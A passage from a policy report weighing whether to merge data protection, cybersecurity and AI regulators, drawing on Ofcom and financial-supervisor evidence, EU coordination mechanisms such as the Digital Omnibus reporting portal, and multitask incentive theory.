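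The National Audit Office's second report, *The effectiveness of converged regulation* (2010), put Ofcom's spending, excluding additional responsibilities, 27% below that of its predecessors in real terms, which would mean a saving of roughly £45 million a year. But Ofcom's five largest efficiency programmes had saved only about £23 million since 2004. These savings averaged 3% a year, about what the government was demanding of its departments, and the auditors noted that a newly merged body should have done better. A parliamentary committee later found it impossible to tell whether Ofcom had recovered the cost of its creation, according to the Journalism.co.uk article *Ofcom must do more to prove value for money, finds Commons report*.

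The gains in coordination are easier to see, although the evidence for them is mostly opinion. For the 2006 review, the auditors interviewed 19 companies, trade associations and consumer representatives. The interviewees were very positive about Ofcom's joined-up approach and its capability, and mostly positive about service, access and certainty. They had mixed views on duplication, the number of contacts, and the cost and burden of regulation. This is surprising because the government had promised companies one regulator in place of up to five. Some interviewees were annoyed about repaying the loan, and some about the consultations for four large policy reviews that Ofcom had started in its first year, so their views might have improved later.

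Several interviewees credited Ofcom with opening BT's local telephone lines to competitors, and said the old regulators could not have done it. The average monthly bill for a set of phone and broadband services fell from £91 in 2003 to £76 in 2005. But prices had been falling before the merger, and only one of the five old regulators, Oftel, had been responsible for telephone lines, so a stronger Oftel might have achieved as much without a merger.

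The auditors could not say more because the government had set no measurable goals for the merger and nobody had collected figures from the old regulators for later comparison. Even in 2010 they could not reach a conclusion on value for money, because Ofcom had not defined how to judge success. Their main advice to other governments was to decide what to measure and record it while the old agencies still exist. They also recommended a separate budget for the merger and the early appointment of its leaders, including a finance director. Ofcom's finance director arrived seven months after it opened. Sir John Bourn, then head of the National Audit Office, judged the merger an early success, but in the announcement of the office's report, *The creation of Ofcom*, he warned that mergers are "fraught with difficulty and costs".

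### Single financial supervisors around the world

A single merger can't show what would have happened without it. Financial supervision offers many more cases and, unlike communications regulation, has international standards and outside assessors who grade countries against them.

Čihák and Podpiera used these grades, most of which came from a joint programme of the IMF and the World Bank. The banking grades covered 30 items, each scored from 1 (noncompliant) to 4 (compliant), so a country's total could range from 30 to 120. Of the 65 countries in their sample, 12 had a single supervisor for banking, insurance and securities, and those 12 scored about 14 points higher than the others on average. But single supervisors are more common in rich countries, which tend to have better regulators anyway. When the researchers allowed for the general quality of regulation, the gap fell to about 8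 points. When they allowed for income per person, it fell to about 5, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Single supervisors did better outside banking. The researchers had grades in all three sectors for 36 countries, and they divided each sector's standards into four parts, such as the supervisor's day-to-day practices and consumer protection. After allowing for income, single supervisors scored significantly higher, by 0.34 to 0.42 points on the four-point scale, on two of the four parts in insurance and two in securities, but on none in banking. Three of those four results pass only a lenient test, with a 10% risk of a false positive. About one of the twelve comparisons would pass that test by chance, so the four positive results are suggestive but not strong evidence.

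The researchers also asked whether single supervisors treat the three sectors more evenly. To measure how far apart a country's three scores were, they divided the standard deviation by the average. Suppose a country scores 3.6 for banking, 3.0 for insurance and 2.4 for securities. The standard deviation is 0.6 and the average is 3.0, giving a ratio of 0.20. Having a single supervisor was associated with a ratio about 0.04 lower, which in this example would bring the scores to roughly 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5. That is a modest improvement, and it is the kind a merger should produce.

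The mergers produced no clear saving in staff. In 14 countries that merged their supervisors between 1998 and 2002, the number of supervisory staff grew by an average of 16% from 1996 to 2003, compared with 23% across all 61 countries with data. The difference was not statistically significant. The merged agencies may have saved on support staff, whom the figures left out, or they may have taken on new duties.

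A larger study by the same researchers, Čihák and Podpiera's *Integrated financial supervision* (2008), covered 84 countries and again associated integration with better supervision of insurance and securities and with more consistency between sectors. It also found some support for a "twin peaks" arrangement, in which one agency checks that financial firms are sound and another checks how they treat customers. The research on banking is less consistent. *Architecture of Financial Supervisory Authorities and the Basel Core Principles*, which covers 116 countries, reports a positive association between integration and compliance with the banking standards.

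All of these studies compare countries by how well they comply with supervisory standards, and a supervisor can comply with a standard and still miss a looming crisis. As Čihák and Podpiera acknowledge, the studies also can't rule out that governments tend to merge supervisors that are already good.

Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, and Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in a journal version also titled *The economic crisis*, examined whether the way a country organised supervision had helped its economy cope with the 2008 financial crisis. The journal version covers 102 countries and measures consolidation with an index related to the fragmentation score described earlier, except that a high number means that few agencies do most of the supervising. The 2011 version measured resilience by average economic growth in 2008 and 2009, according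 to Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro (2013), in *Good bye light touch?*. Countries with more consolidated supervision were less resilient.

These results do not show that the mergers made the recession worse. Growth over two years also depends on exports, house prices, government spending and other factors that no financial supervisor controls. The researchers also found that countries with more independent and accountable supervisors had been less resilient, and it is hard to see how accountability could deepen a recession. A likelier explanation is that rich countries with large, open financial sectors had both the most modern supervisors and the most exposure to the crisis. Two other studies that Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro review found that richer countries suffered more. To isolate the supervisor's effect, a statistical model would have to control for all of that exposure.

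The two groups of studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. One group measured how closely supervisors followed international standards, mostly before the crisis, and the other measured how economies performed during it. A single supervisor could have followed the standards more closely than three separate ones and still have missed the danger if the standards did not cover it. The crisis studies do undermine the belief, common before 2008, that better-organised supervision would make the whole economy safer.

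Both groups also came to see merit in having two agencies, but they would divide the work differently. Čihák and Podpiera favoured the twin peaks model, in which one agency oversees the soundness of firms and the other oversees how firms treat customers. Bocconi University's *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*, an account of the 2011 study, reports that the researchers wanted one agency to watch the stability of the whole financial system and another to supervise individual firms, so that each could act as a check on the other. Masciandaro and Quintyn's *The governance of financial supervision* (2016) reviewed three decades of reforms and found that neither theory nor practice offered a clear answer on the best structure.

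A government deciding who should regulate AI does not yet have even this much evidence, because AI regulators are too new to have comparable grades.

### The bill and the calendar

Governments have underestimated the cost of other mergers as well. Scotland's public auditor examined four that created or reshaped agencies for skills, care inspection, the arts and the sea. Carrying them out cost at least £12 million more than the £30 million originally forecast, according to Public Sector Executive's *Scotland must learn lessons from public sector mergers*. The government had expected net savings of about £63 million over the first four to five years, but the auditor found "broad assumptions" behind that figure and warned that the savings might be much lower.

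Savings in one part of government can also become costs in another. In 2012 the British government was closing and combining public bodies and expected to save £2.6 billion. The National Audit Office calculated in *Reorganising central government bodies* (2012) that taking over functions from the abolished bodies would cost other parts of central and local government about £390 million, or 15% of that sum. About a third of the expected savings came from abolishing England's regional development agencies and Becta, an education technology agency. Ending an activity can save a lot, but a merged regulator still has to enforce all of the old laws.

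For AI, the time a merger takes may be a bigger problem than the money. The European Commission proposed an EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021. The EU adopted the necessary law in 2024, and the authority began work in July 2025. It will not directly supervise selected financial firms until 2028. The authority is a new body and not a straightforward merger, but like a merged agency, it had to wait for a law, leaders, offices and staff before it could do useful work.

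Ofcom opened three years after the merger that created it was announced. If a government announced a merger of its data protection, cybersecurity and AI regulators in December 2026 and moved just as fast, the new agency would open in December 2029, two years after the EU's rules on hiring and credit-scoring systems start to apply. During those two years, agencies due to be abolished would have to enforce the rules for the first time.

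Britain has nevertheless returned to mergers in two other fields. In March 2025 the government announced that it would move the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the networks behind card payments and bank transfers, into the Financial Conduct Authority. Payment companies had complained about having to deal with three regulators, these two and the Bank of England. Because the Payment Systems Regulator was already a subsidiary of the Financial Conduct Authority and worked from the same building, the merger should be cheap, but there is also less to gain from it.

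The plan for water is more ambitious. In July 2025, after a review led by Sir Jon Cunliffe, the government said it would abolish Ofwat, which controls what water companies in England and Wales can charge. A new regulator would combine Ofwat's work in England with that of the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water duties of the Environment Agency and Natural England. The government argued that overlapping regulators had failed customers and the environment. The plan also splits the Environment Agency's work. The agency would lose its supervision of water companies but keep jobs such as flood defence, so it and the new regulator would have to coordinate over the same rivers. Both British mergers require legislation, and their results won't be clear for years.

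### When the gains appeared

Mergers brought the clearest gains where the same companies already worked in sectors that had separate regulators. Communications companies were selling television and telephone services together, and banks had joined insurers in large financial groups. Čihák and Podpiera also see a good case for a single supervisor where the financial sector is small or banks dominate it. Data protection, cybersecurity and AI overlap for a chatbot developer, but much less for most of the organisations involved. Many of the breaches reported to the Irish authority, for example, are misdirected letters and emails, which don't call for an AI engineer's expertise. If one case in twenty involves more than one of these fields, a merger disrupts the whole agency to improve the handling of 5% of its cases.

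Gains also depend on whether the rules change along with the agency. Čihák and Podpiera describe two options, each with a drawback. A government can pass a short law that creates the new agency and leaves the existing statutes alone, which gives lobbyists little to contest but keeps the inconsistencies between statutes. Or it can rewrite the statutes and risk losing protections that earlier governments fought for. Britain rewrote much of its communications law when it set up Ofcom. An EU country that merged its digital regulators would have less freedom to rewrite its rules, because the GDPR and the AI Act apply directly and no national parliament can harmonise them.

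Ofcom's leaders made it hard for the old agencies to survive as divisions within the new regulator by organising staff into mixed project teams, offering new terms of employment and moving the London staff into a new headquarters. About two and a half years after Ofcom opened, the auditors held discussion groups with staff and found a fair degree of integration, although they could not assemble a group from the old television regulator. The offices that staff left empty were the largest single item in the cost of the merger, so a government that avoids that expense by leaving everyone where they are may also lose much of the benefit.

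## Coordination between agencies that stay separate

A government that does not want to spend three years on a merger can keep its regulators separate and get them to work together. The tools range from agreements that depend on goodwill to laws that take a decision away from one agency.

| Tool | What passes between the agencies | Who can refuse | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Information, and promises about who does what | Either agency, usually without penalty | When the agencies are busy or are rivals |
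| Joint guidance | An agreed reading of two laws | Either agency, by not signing | On the points they left out because they could not agree |
| Seconded staff | People and what they know | The agency that would lend them | When a dispute needs a decision, which a visitor can't make |
| Coordination forum | Plans, warnings and research | Any member | When a member would rather not settle |
| Legal duty to consult | A question or a draft, and a reply | Nobody can skip the consultation, but the agency that asked can usually reject the advice | When the agency has already made up its mind |
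| Lead authority with the final word | A draft decision and objections to it | The lead can overrule the others | When the lead is slow or favours its own mission |
| Shared portal for reports | Companies' incident reports | Nobody, once a law requires its use | When the laws behind it still ask different questions |

The portal comes last because a law would compel everyone to use it, but it only moves information and can't settle a dispute.

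### Agreements that depend on goodwill

A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement that usually has no legal force. In the dispute over when to tell users about the stolen conversations, a memorandum could commit the data protection authority and the cybersecurity agency to phone each other before giving the developer an order. Sometimes a call would be enough to settle the dispute. For example, if the intruder is already selling the conversations, the cybersecurity agency has little to gain from keeping the theft secret.

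Memoranda can restrict information sharing as well as encourage it. Britain's ICO and NCSC signed one in 2023 under which the NCSC will not pass on what an organisation has told it in confidence unless the organisation agrees. This helps the NCSC keep victims' trust, but it means the ICO can't count on the NCSC to tell it about a breach. A memorandum also can't authorise agencies to share information that a statute requires them to keep secret. And if every pair of agencies signs its own memorandum, three agencies need three memoranda and ten agencies need 45.

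Joint guidance goes further because the agencies have to agree on what their laws mean. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, have proposed joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest online platforms to open up to competitors. *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, welcomes the guidelines but notes that they are long and leave questions open.

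The DMA also raises a question that good guidance could settle. Opening a platform to other companies' apps can let in malicious software, so the law contains exemptions for security. But it does not explain in detail whether any security risk, however small, justifies keeping the platform closed, or whether a large gain in competition can outweigh a small risk. Regulators can work out an answer before a particular case arises, when companies have less reason to resist compromise. CERRE also warns that companies can "weaponise" one policy aim against another, for example by citing security to resist competition. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which the DMA regulates, gave support or input to the series in which CERRE published this work. CERRE's complaints about legal uncertainty may suit these companies, but its warning about using one policy aim against another does not.

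Joint guidance only works if both agencies want it, and they can finish a document by leaving out whatever they disagree about.

### The British forum and the European ones

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is the model for several other forums. The ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority set it up in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum can't fine a company or overrule a member, so if the ICO and Ofcom disagree about a case, they have to reach an agreement themselves or act separately.

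The forum's work is therefore mostly advice, research and planning. In 2024 it opened the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot service where a company could get informal advice from all four regulators by submitting one question. The members also lend the forum staff. In *Breaking Silos*, Wiewiórowski describes a permanent commitment of people from each regulator, who develop a shared understanding of subjects such as digital identity and AI agents. Unlike a memorandum, a year's secondment beside engineers from another regulator can teach a lawyer whom to call and how to tell whether an objection is serious.

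None of the forum's four members is a cybersecurity agency. The ICO can use the forum to discuss a chatbot with Ofcom, but it has to deal with the NCSC separately. There is a case for leaving the NCSC out, because it is not a regulator and companies might hesitate to ask it for help if it sat on a committee with four bodies that can fine them. But without it, Britain's forum, often cited as the alternative to a merger, does not connect data protection, cybersecurity and AI. The forum is better evidence about how a data protection authority cooperates with regulators of markets and media.

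The Dutch version adds an early warning system, which would help in the stolen-data example. According to Wiewiórowski, Dutch regulators have begun using it to tell each other when they open an investigation, and they also hold joint meetings with companies. Sending a warning takes almost no effort, and it arrives before either agency has taken a public position. CERRE lists similar networks in France, Germany and Ireland.

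At EU level there are two main attempts at a forum. The older, the Digital Clearinghouse, was a voluntary network of data protection, consumer and competition authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposed it in 2016, and it had held seven meetings by June 2020. In January 2025 the EDPS published a concept note for a successor, Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, with a section on "the need for legislative intervention". A year later the EDPS gathered regulators and academics in Brussels to discuss what the new body should look like.

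Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, reported from that event that regulators want to exchange information without damaging the fairness of their proceedings, but are often unsure how far the law lets them cooperate. If a company hands documents to one regulator under a particular law and another regulator uses them to fine it, the company will ask a court to overturn the fine. A clearer legal basis for sharing information might therefore improve cooperation more than another committee would.

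The other forum, the high-level group for the DMA, already has a legal basis. It brings together five European networks of regulators, for competition, consumer protection, data protection, telecommunications and media. The group advises the Commission on enforcing the DMA and on how it interacts with other laws. It has set up subgroups on data, AI and connecting messaging services.

| | Digital Clearinghouse 2.0 | High-level group for the DMA |
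|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed | In operation, under the DMA |
| Subject | The EU's digital laws generally | The DMA and its overlap with other laws |
| Who takes the initiative | The EDPS | The European Commission |
| Main difficulty | Unclear limits on sharing information | A narrow role and no power over cases |

CERRE severely criticizes the high-level group. The group discusses general policy and can't handle individual cases. Its members do not participate equally, because the Commission largely controls the agenda. The group is not very transparent, and it includes no cybersecurity authorities, although the DMA's openness requirements raise obvious security questions. If the stolen conversations had come from a platform covered by the DMA, the group could have discussed in general terms how data protection should fit with the DMA, but it could not have told anyone whether to warn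 the users.

A wider membership would fix only part of this. CERRE also points out that regulators in different fields come from different professional cultures and that EU countries divide the work between agencies in different ways. A Dutch official and a Spanish official with the same job title may have different powers, so a European forum can reach an agreement that some participants lack the national powers to carry out.

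### Duties to consult and the power to decide

A legal duty to consult rules out one way of refusing to cooperate, because an agency has to ask for the other's views even if it dislikes that agency or expects an unwelcome answer.

The EU's highest court described a duty to cooperate in a 2023 case about Meta. Germany's competition authority had decided that Meta was abusing its market power, partly because it combined people's data in ways that broke the GDPR, which other authorities enforce. The court allowed the competition authority to consider the GDPR, provided it cooperated with the data protection authorities. If those authorities have already ruled on the same conduct, the competition authority can't depart from their reading of the GDPR, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If they are still investigating, or if it is unsure what they would decide, it has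 to consult them. If they don't reply within a reasonable time, it can continue its own investigation.

CERRE traces this duty to the principle of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, so it can apply even where no statute states it. The rule about silence stops an overworked data protection authority from blocking a case by not answering a letter. But the duty deals with two authorities that might read the same law differently, and it helps little when each reads its own law correctly and the two laws require opposite things, as with the warning and the week of silence.

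Regulators that don't coordinate also risk having their fines overturned. In 2022, in a case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the same court ruled that two authorities can punish a company for the same conduct under different laws only if they meet several conditions, including coordinating their proceedings.

Under any duty to consult, an agency can hear another's advice and still do what it had already planned. Legislators can make this harder by requiring the agency to publish the advice and its reasons for rejecting it. Publication would also keep the disagreement visible, which a merger might not. Legislators could instead require the other agency's consent, but then each agency has a veto, and a company waiting for a decision may never get one.

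Giving one body the final say can prevent deadlock between agencies. The GDPR uses a version of this for companies that operate in several EU countries. The authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board decides. In December 2022 the board overruled Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had accepted that Meta could, in principle, rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising.

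However, all the members of that board enforce the same law. If a cybersecurity agency led the case of the stolen conversations, it would have to weigh users' privacy against its chance of catching the intruder, and it would probably give too much weight to catching the intruder. A data protection authority leading the case would have the opposite bias.

Legislators could settle some of these conflicts in advance. For example, a law could let the cybersecurity agency delay a warning to users by up to seven days, then leave the decision to the data protection authority. Seven days would sometimes be too long or too short, but the developer would know which agency to obey, and the agencies could stay separate. This only works for conflicts that legislators can foresee, which is a serious limit in a field as new as AI.

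### One portal for incident reports

The most ambitious plan to coordinate the three fields is the single entry point for reports in the EU's Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 under the slogan "report once, share many". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would build and run the portal by expanding a platform already planned for reports about insecure products.

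Under the Commission's plan, a company would submit one notification through the portal. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, the portal would forward reports under the NIS2 Directive to the national incident response teams or authorities that already receive them. The company could add information later. ENISA would have to test the portal for each law within 18 months of the Omnibus entering into force, and companies could start using it only after the Commission had confirmed that it worked. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that companies would need another way to report if the portal went down.

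The portal would not cover the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws it would affect, including the GDPR, NIS2 and rules for banks, critical infrastructure, digital identity and connected products. In the hypothetical theft, the developer could use one form for the conversations but would still have to report the stolen weights separately to the AI Office. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that the portal should include the AI Act.

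In March 2026, the EU's data protection authorities repeated their support for a single entry point, according to CENTR's *EU policy update March 2026* (2026). The same month, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections to it in *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), which the Council of the EU circulated.

The six governments saw an incident report as a request for help as well as a legal duty. A hospital under attack needs to talk to a national response team that it already trusts and that knows the health sector. The governments worried that a European portal would interfere with this direct contact. They added that most organisations operate in one or a few countries and would gain little from a portal, and that collecting reports from 27 countries in one place would create a tempting target for attackers.

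A hospital that reports through a portal can still phone its national team. The security objection is stronger, because reports can describe weaknesses that a victim has not yet fixed. The Commission's plan would generally have barred ENISA from reading the reports, but an attacker might still have been able to. National portals are targets too, but a successful attack on one would expose only that country's reports. CENTR, which represents the registries that run national internet domains such as .de and .fr, also supported simpler reporting but was concerned about the resilience of a single EU-level portal.

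The member states gradually replaced the Commission's idea. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would have each country set up a national entry point. ENISA would run only an information website, where a company could find out which reports it owed and follow a link to the right national portal. The draft forbids the website from accepting or storing reports. Countries could connect their existing systems, and would only have to "endeavour" to make their portals work with one another.

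The draft would also require the Commission to report, within six months of the Omnibus entering into force, on how the laws differ in their definitions, thresholds, deadlines and forms. ENISA would then write guidelines on aligning them. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), companies would have to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. That would reduce paperwork, but the authorities would also hear about fewer breaches.

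A vote planned for the end of June was postponed after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech trade association AAVIT. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the national entry points and the EU information website, and included provisions on harmonised and cross-border reports (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports German objections about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. On incident reports, Germany had largely got what it asked for in March.

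The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position before the two can negotiate, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. In June, two of Parliament's committees published a joint draft that includes cybersecurity measures, according to MLex.

If the Council's version is adopted, the developer in San Francisco will get a clearer website and perhaps a single portal in the country of its European headquarters. Its business customers in other countries will use other portals. The change would help companies that don't know where to report more than those that know but have to report many times.

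National authorities have meanwhile made progress on a smaller scale. On 26 May 2026, the NIS2 cooperation group of member states, the Commission and ENISA adopted common templates for incident reports, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission plans to make them mandatory, according to CADE's *EU cybersecurity group agrees common templates for NIS2 incident reporting*. The templates cover only one law, but the authorities agreed on them while the dispute over the portal continued.

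### Whether a forum is enough

The case against forums is that they work best when the members already agree. An agency that expects to lose an argument can keep the issue off the agenda, send a junior official or carry on as before. CERRE would prefer a structure with some hierarchy, in which somebody can quickly make a final decision for the whole EU. It worries that otherwise the most powerful agencies will get their way. The high-level group cannot take up cases, which supports this view.

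Defenders of forums can reply that most coordination problems come from poor communication rather than open conflict. Two regulators may ask for the same documents because neither knew of the other's investigation, or publish different definitions because nobody compared drafts. An early warning or a shared template deals with these problems without new headquarters, layoffs or years of staff worrying about their jobs.

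The disagreement depends largely on how much of a merger's benefit a forum can capture. Suppose better coordination would be worth £10 million a year, and a merger that achieved all of it would cost £80 million, roughly what the auditors traced for Ofcom. A forum that costs £2 million a year and captures 60% of the benefit yields a net £4 million a year. The merger would yield £6 million a year more than that, so it would take more than 13 years to recover its initial cost. If the forum captures only 20%, it just covers its expenses, and the merger pays for itself in eight years.

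Nobody has good figures for that calculation for digital regulators. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' findings on jointly written rules favour separate agencies that cooperate, but writing a rule together takes far more commitment than attending a meeting. Wiewiórowski's examples from Britain and the Netherlands describe what regulators do together, but don't show whether this reduced the number of contradictory orders companies received. CERRE's criticisms concern the design of the high-level group and don't measure its effects.

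An average would also obscure the most important cases. A forum might prevent a hundred duplicate document requests but fail in a single emergency where two agencies give opposite orders about a dangerous AI model. A government needs a rule for who decides in such an emergency, and it can write one without merging the agencies.

Coordinating separate agencies is not always much faster than merging them. Regulators can start a forum or an early-warning system within months, but a portal or a binding duty may need legislation. If the Digital Omnibus entered into force in July 2027, the June draft would give ENISA until January 2029 to supply the software that countries could use for their national portals. That would be more than three years after the Commission's proposal, slightly longer than Britain took to create Ofcom.

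A government unsure whether to merge its regulators could start with inexpensive coordination tools and record every case in which two regulators gave a company conflicting orders, including how long they took to resolve it. If the regulators settle nearly all of these cases within days, a merger would add little. If the same two agencies keep getting stuck on the same question, the government will know which decision to assign by law to one agency, and which two agencies to consider merging if that fails.

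## What happens when one agency has several missions

The head of a merged agency must divide one budget and one staff among several missions. Most of the decisions are small, such as whether the next hire will answer complaints or test AI models. If nearly all of them favour the same mission, the agency will drift towards it, even though nobody decided that the others mattered less.

### Why countable work crowds out the rest

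Some American school reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents worried that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) used this dispute to introduce a model of any worker with several tasks, and found conditions under which the opponents would be right.

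In a simple version of the model, a worker divides their effort between two tasks. The employer can't observe effort, only a measure of the results of each task, x₁ and x₂, which depends on effort and luck. The employer pays

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed salary, and α₁ and α₂ are the bonuses for each unit of measured results. An extra hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so the worker will do both only if an extra hour earns the same in each, which means that α₁ must equal α₂. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first task will draw the worker away from the second.

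If the second task is essential, the best bonus for the first is therefore also zero, however well the employer can measure that task. This result depends on people doing a fair amount of work for a fixed salary. Without a bonus they have no reason to prefer either task, so they are willing to divide their time as the employer asks.

Suppose a merged regulator has 40 officials who each work 20 days a month. It asks each official to spend ten days on data breach complaints, closing five a day, and ten days testing AI models. If all 40 do their testing, the annual chance of an AI disaster costing £10 billion falls from 2% to 1%. The regulator then introduces a bonus of £10 for each complaint closed. A day of complaints now pays £50 more than a day of testing, so all the officials stop testing.

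| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints closed by each official per month | 50 | 100 |
| Complaints closed by the regulator per year | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| Chance of an AI disaster each year | 1% | 2% |
| Expected cost of disasters per year | £100m | £200m |
| Chance of five years without a disaster | 95% | 90% |

If closing a complaint is worth £200 to the public, closing the extra 24,000 a year is worth £4.8 million, while the extra risk costs £100 million a year on average. But after five years, the regulator's record would probably look excellent, because it would have closed twice as many complaints and there is a 90% chance that no disaster would have happened.

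It would be very hard to correct this by also rewarding officials for avoiding disasters, and much cheaper to abolish the £10 bonus. An official who goes back to testing gives up £6,000 a year in bonuses and lowers the annual chance of a disaster by about one in 4,000. To make testing equally attractive, the regulator would have to promise each official £24 million for every year without a disaster, and it would have to pay nearly every year, whether or not anyone had tested anything.

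The two tasks compete for time in this example, but they could also help each other. If testers can use complaints about a chatbot to decide where to look for faults, an official who works harder on complaints also finds testing easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that in such cases a stronger reward for the measurable task makes sense. They also suggest restricting what else people may do when their work is hard to measure. A regulator could, for instance, forbid its testers to take on complaints. Such rules may be a reasonable substitute for rewards that nobody can design, even if they look like pointless bureaucracy.

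### Which tasks belong together

Figures that are easy to count, such as complaints closed, can affect who gets promoted and how much money an agency receives, even though few regulators pay officials by the complaint. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) models officials who work for their reputations and finds that having several missions weakens their incentives, especially when outsiders don't know which missions the agency is pursuing. If a merged regulator closes fewer complaints one year, its critics can't tell whether its head managed it badly or moved staff to more important work. Good work therefore does less for the head's reputation, which gives the head less reason to do it.

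They also concluded that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. This complicates a merger involving a data protection authority, because the GDPR requires such authorities to be independent. A government that found it hard to judge the merged agency might want closer control over it, but the GDPR would forbid that for at least part of the agency's work.

*Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) summarises the main rules economists have proposed for grouping tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom would group tasks that employers can measure about equally well. Dewatripont and Tirole would separate conflicting tasks, and their work with Jewitt favours focused jobs made up of tasks that need similar skills. By contrast, Laux found that combining tasks can save money when employers can reward workers but not fine them. These workers need generous bonuses to work hard, and making one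 bonus depend on several tasks can reduce the employer's total spending.

Applied to digital regulation, these rules would group tasks that come under different laws. Answering a complaint about a data breach and checking the paperwork for hiring software would belong in one job, because they need similar skills and managers can count how many of each are done. Testing a frontier model has more in common with analysing a cyberattack than with either of those tasks, so model testing and cyberattack analysis would belong together in another job.

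A merged agency could follow this advice by hiring separate staff to handle complaints and test models, so that no official has to choose between the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this split, with strong incentives for the complaint handlers and weak ones for the testers, though it leaves out any benefit from having the same person do both. The head of the agency would still decide how many of each to hire, and ministers and journalists would judge the head partly by the complaints figures. The head would therefore have a reason to favour complaint handling over testing in the agency's budget.

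### How American agencies with several missions performed

Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office rated almost every federal programme using a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. In *Structured to Fail*, Carrigan (2012) took the results part of the ratings for 1,062 programmes, scored from 0 to 100, and combined them into scores for 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets. He also used government surveys that asked staff whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities.

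| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score for results | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and has other missions | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The regulators with other missions did worst. When Carrigan compared agencies within the same department and allowed for their funding, these regulators scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest, a gap equal to a fifth of their average score. Combining other kinds of programme, such as research and grants, mostly made no clear difference, but agencies that combined direct services to the public with other work scored about 11 points lower.

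These agencies' regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, which is practically the same. If the agencies had neglected regulation in favour of their other work, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower, so Carrigan takes this as evidence against the common view that regulation loses out to other missions. But the averages would also come out about equal if half the agencies neglected regulation and half neglected their other missions.

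Confusion among staff explained part of the gap, but regulators with other missions still scored significantly lower when Carrigan compared agencies whose staff were equally clear about their goals. The difference in the survey answers was small, about three percentage points.

The ratings have serious limits. Agencies with a conservative reputation scored higher under the Republican administration. A political difference as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was trying to explain, though the gap remained after he adjusted for this. The ratings also measured whether programmes met their goals, and a Cato Institute review of his later book points out that a heavy-handed regulator could do well on that measure while destroying an industry. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so a few good ones may account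 for much of their high average. Because the budget office rated different programmes in different years, Carrigan couldn't compare an agency before and after it gained or lost a mission.

Carrigan's later paper, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or organisations. The US Social Security Administration had this problem in the late 1970s. Its staff, who were used to helping people claim benefits, had to judge whether claimants were disabled enough to receive them, and the new work put the agency under severe strain.

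By this standard, merging a data protection authority with an AI regulator looks less risky than a merger that also includes a cybersecurity agency, because the first two both restrain companies, while the cybersecurity agency's job is to help them. In the earlier ratings, a merged data and AI regulator might even have counted as an agency that only regulates, the type with the best scores. But none of those agencies combined data protection with AI regulation, and the Financial Services Authority had serious trouble with two missions that were both regulatory.

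Carrigan argues that structure isn't the only cause of an agency's failures. Two missions with conflicting goals can still depend on the same information and staff, so separating them may make both worse. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), which presents his formal model, similarly concludes that competing missions can belong together when the work behind them needs coordination. Carrigan's case study of the Minerals Management Service also found that political pressure and public opinion can determine which mission an agency favours, whatever its structure. A low average score for agencies with several missions doesn't show how well separate agencies would have done the same work.

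Carrigan also describes a cycle in Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018). Politicians break up an agency after a disaster, then put it back together when something else goes wrong 20 years later. Each reorganisation costs a lot of money and replaces one set of problems with another.

### The Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), the single supervisor that replaced ten others, had to make sure banks were safe and treated their customers fairly. The 2000 law that gave it its full powers listed four objectives: confidence in the financial system, public understanding of it, consumer protection and less financial crime. Keeping banks solvent was part of the FSA's job, but the law did not explicitly list it as an objective.

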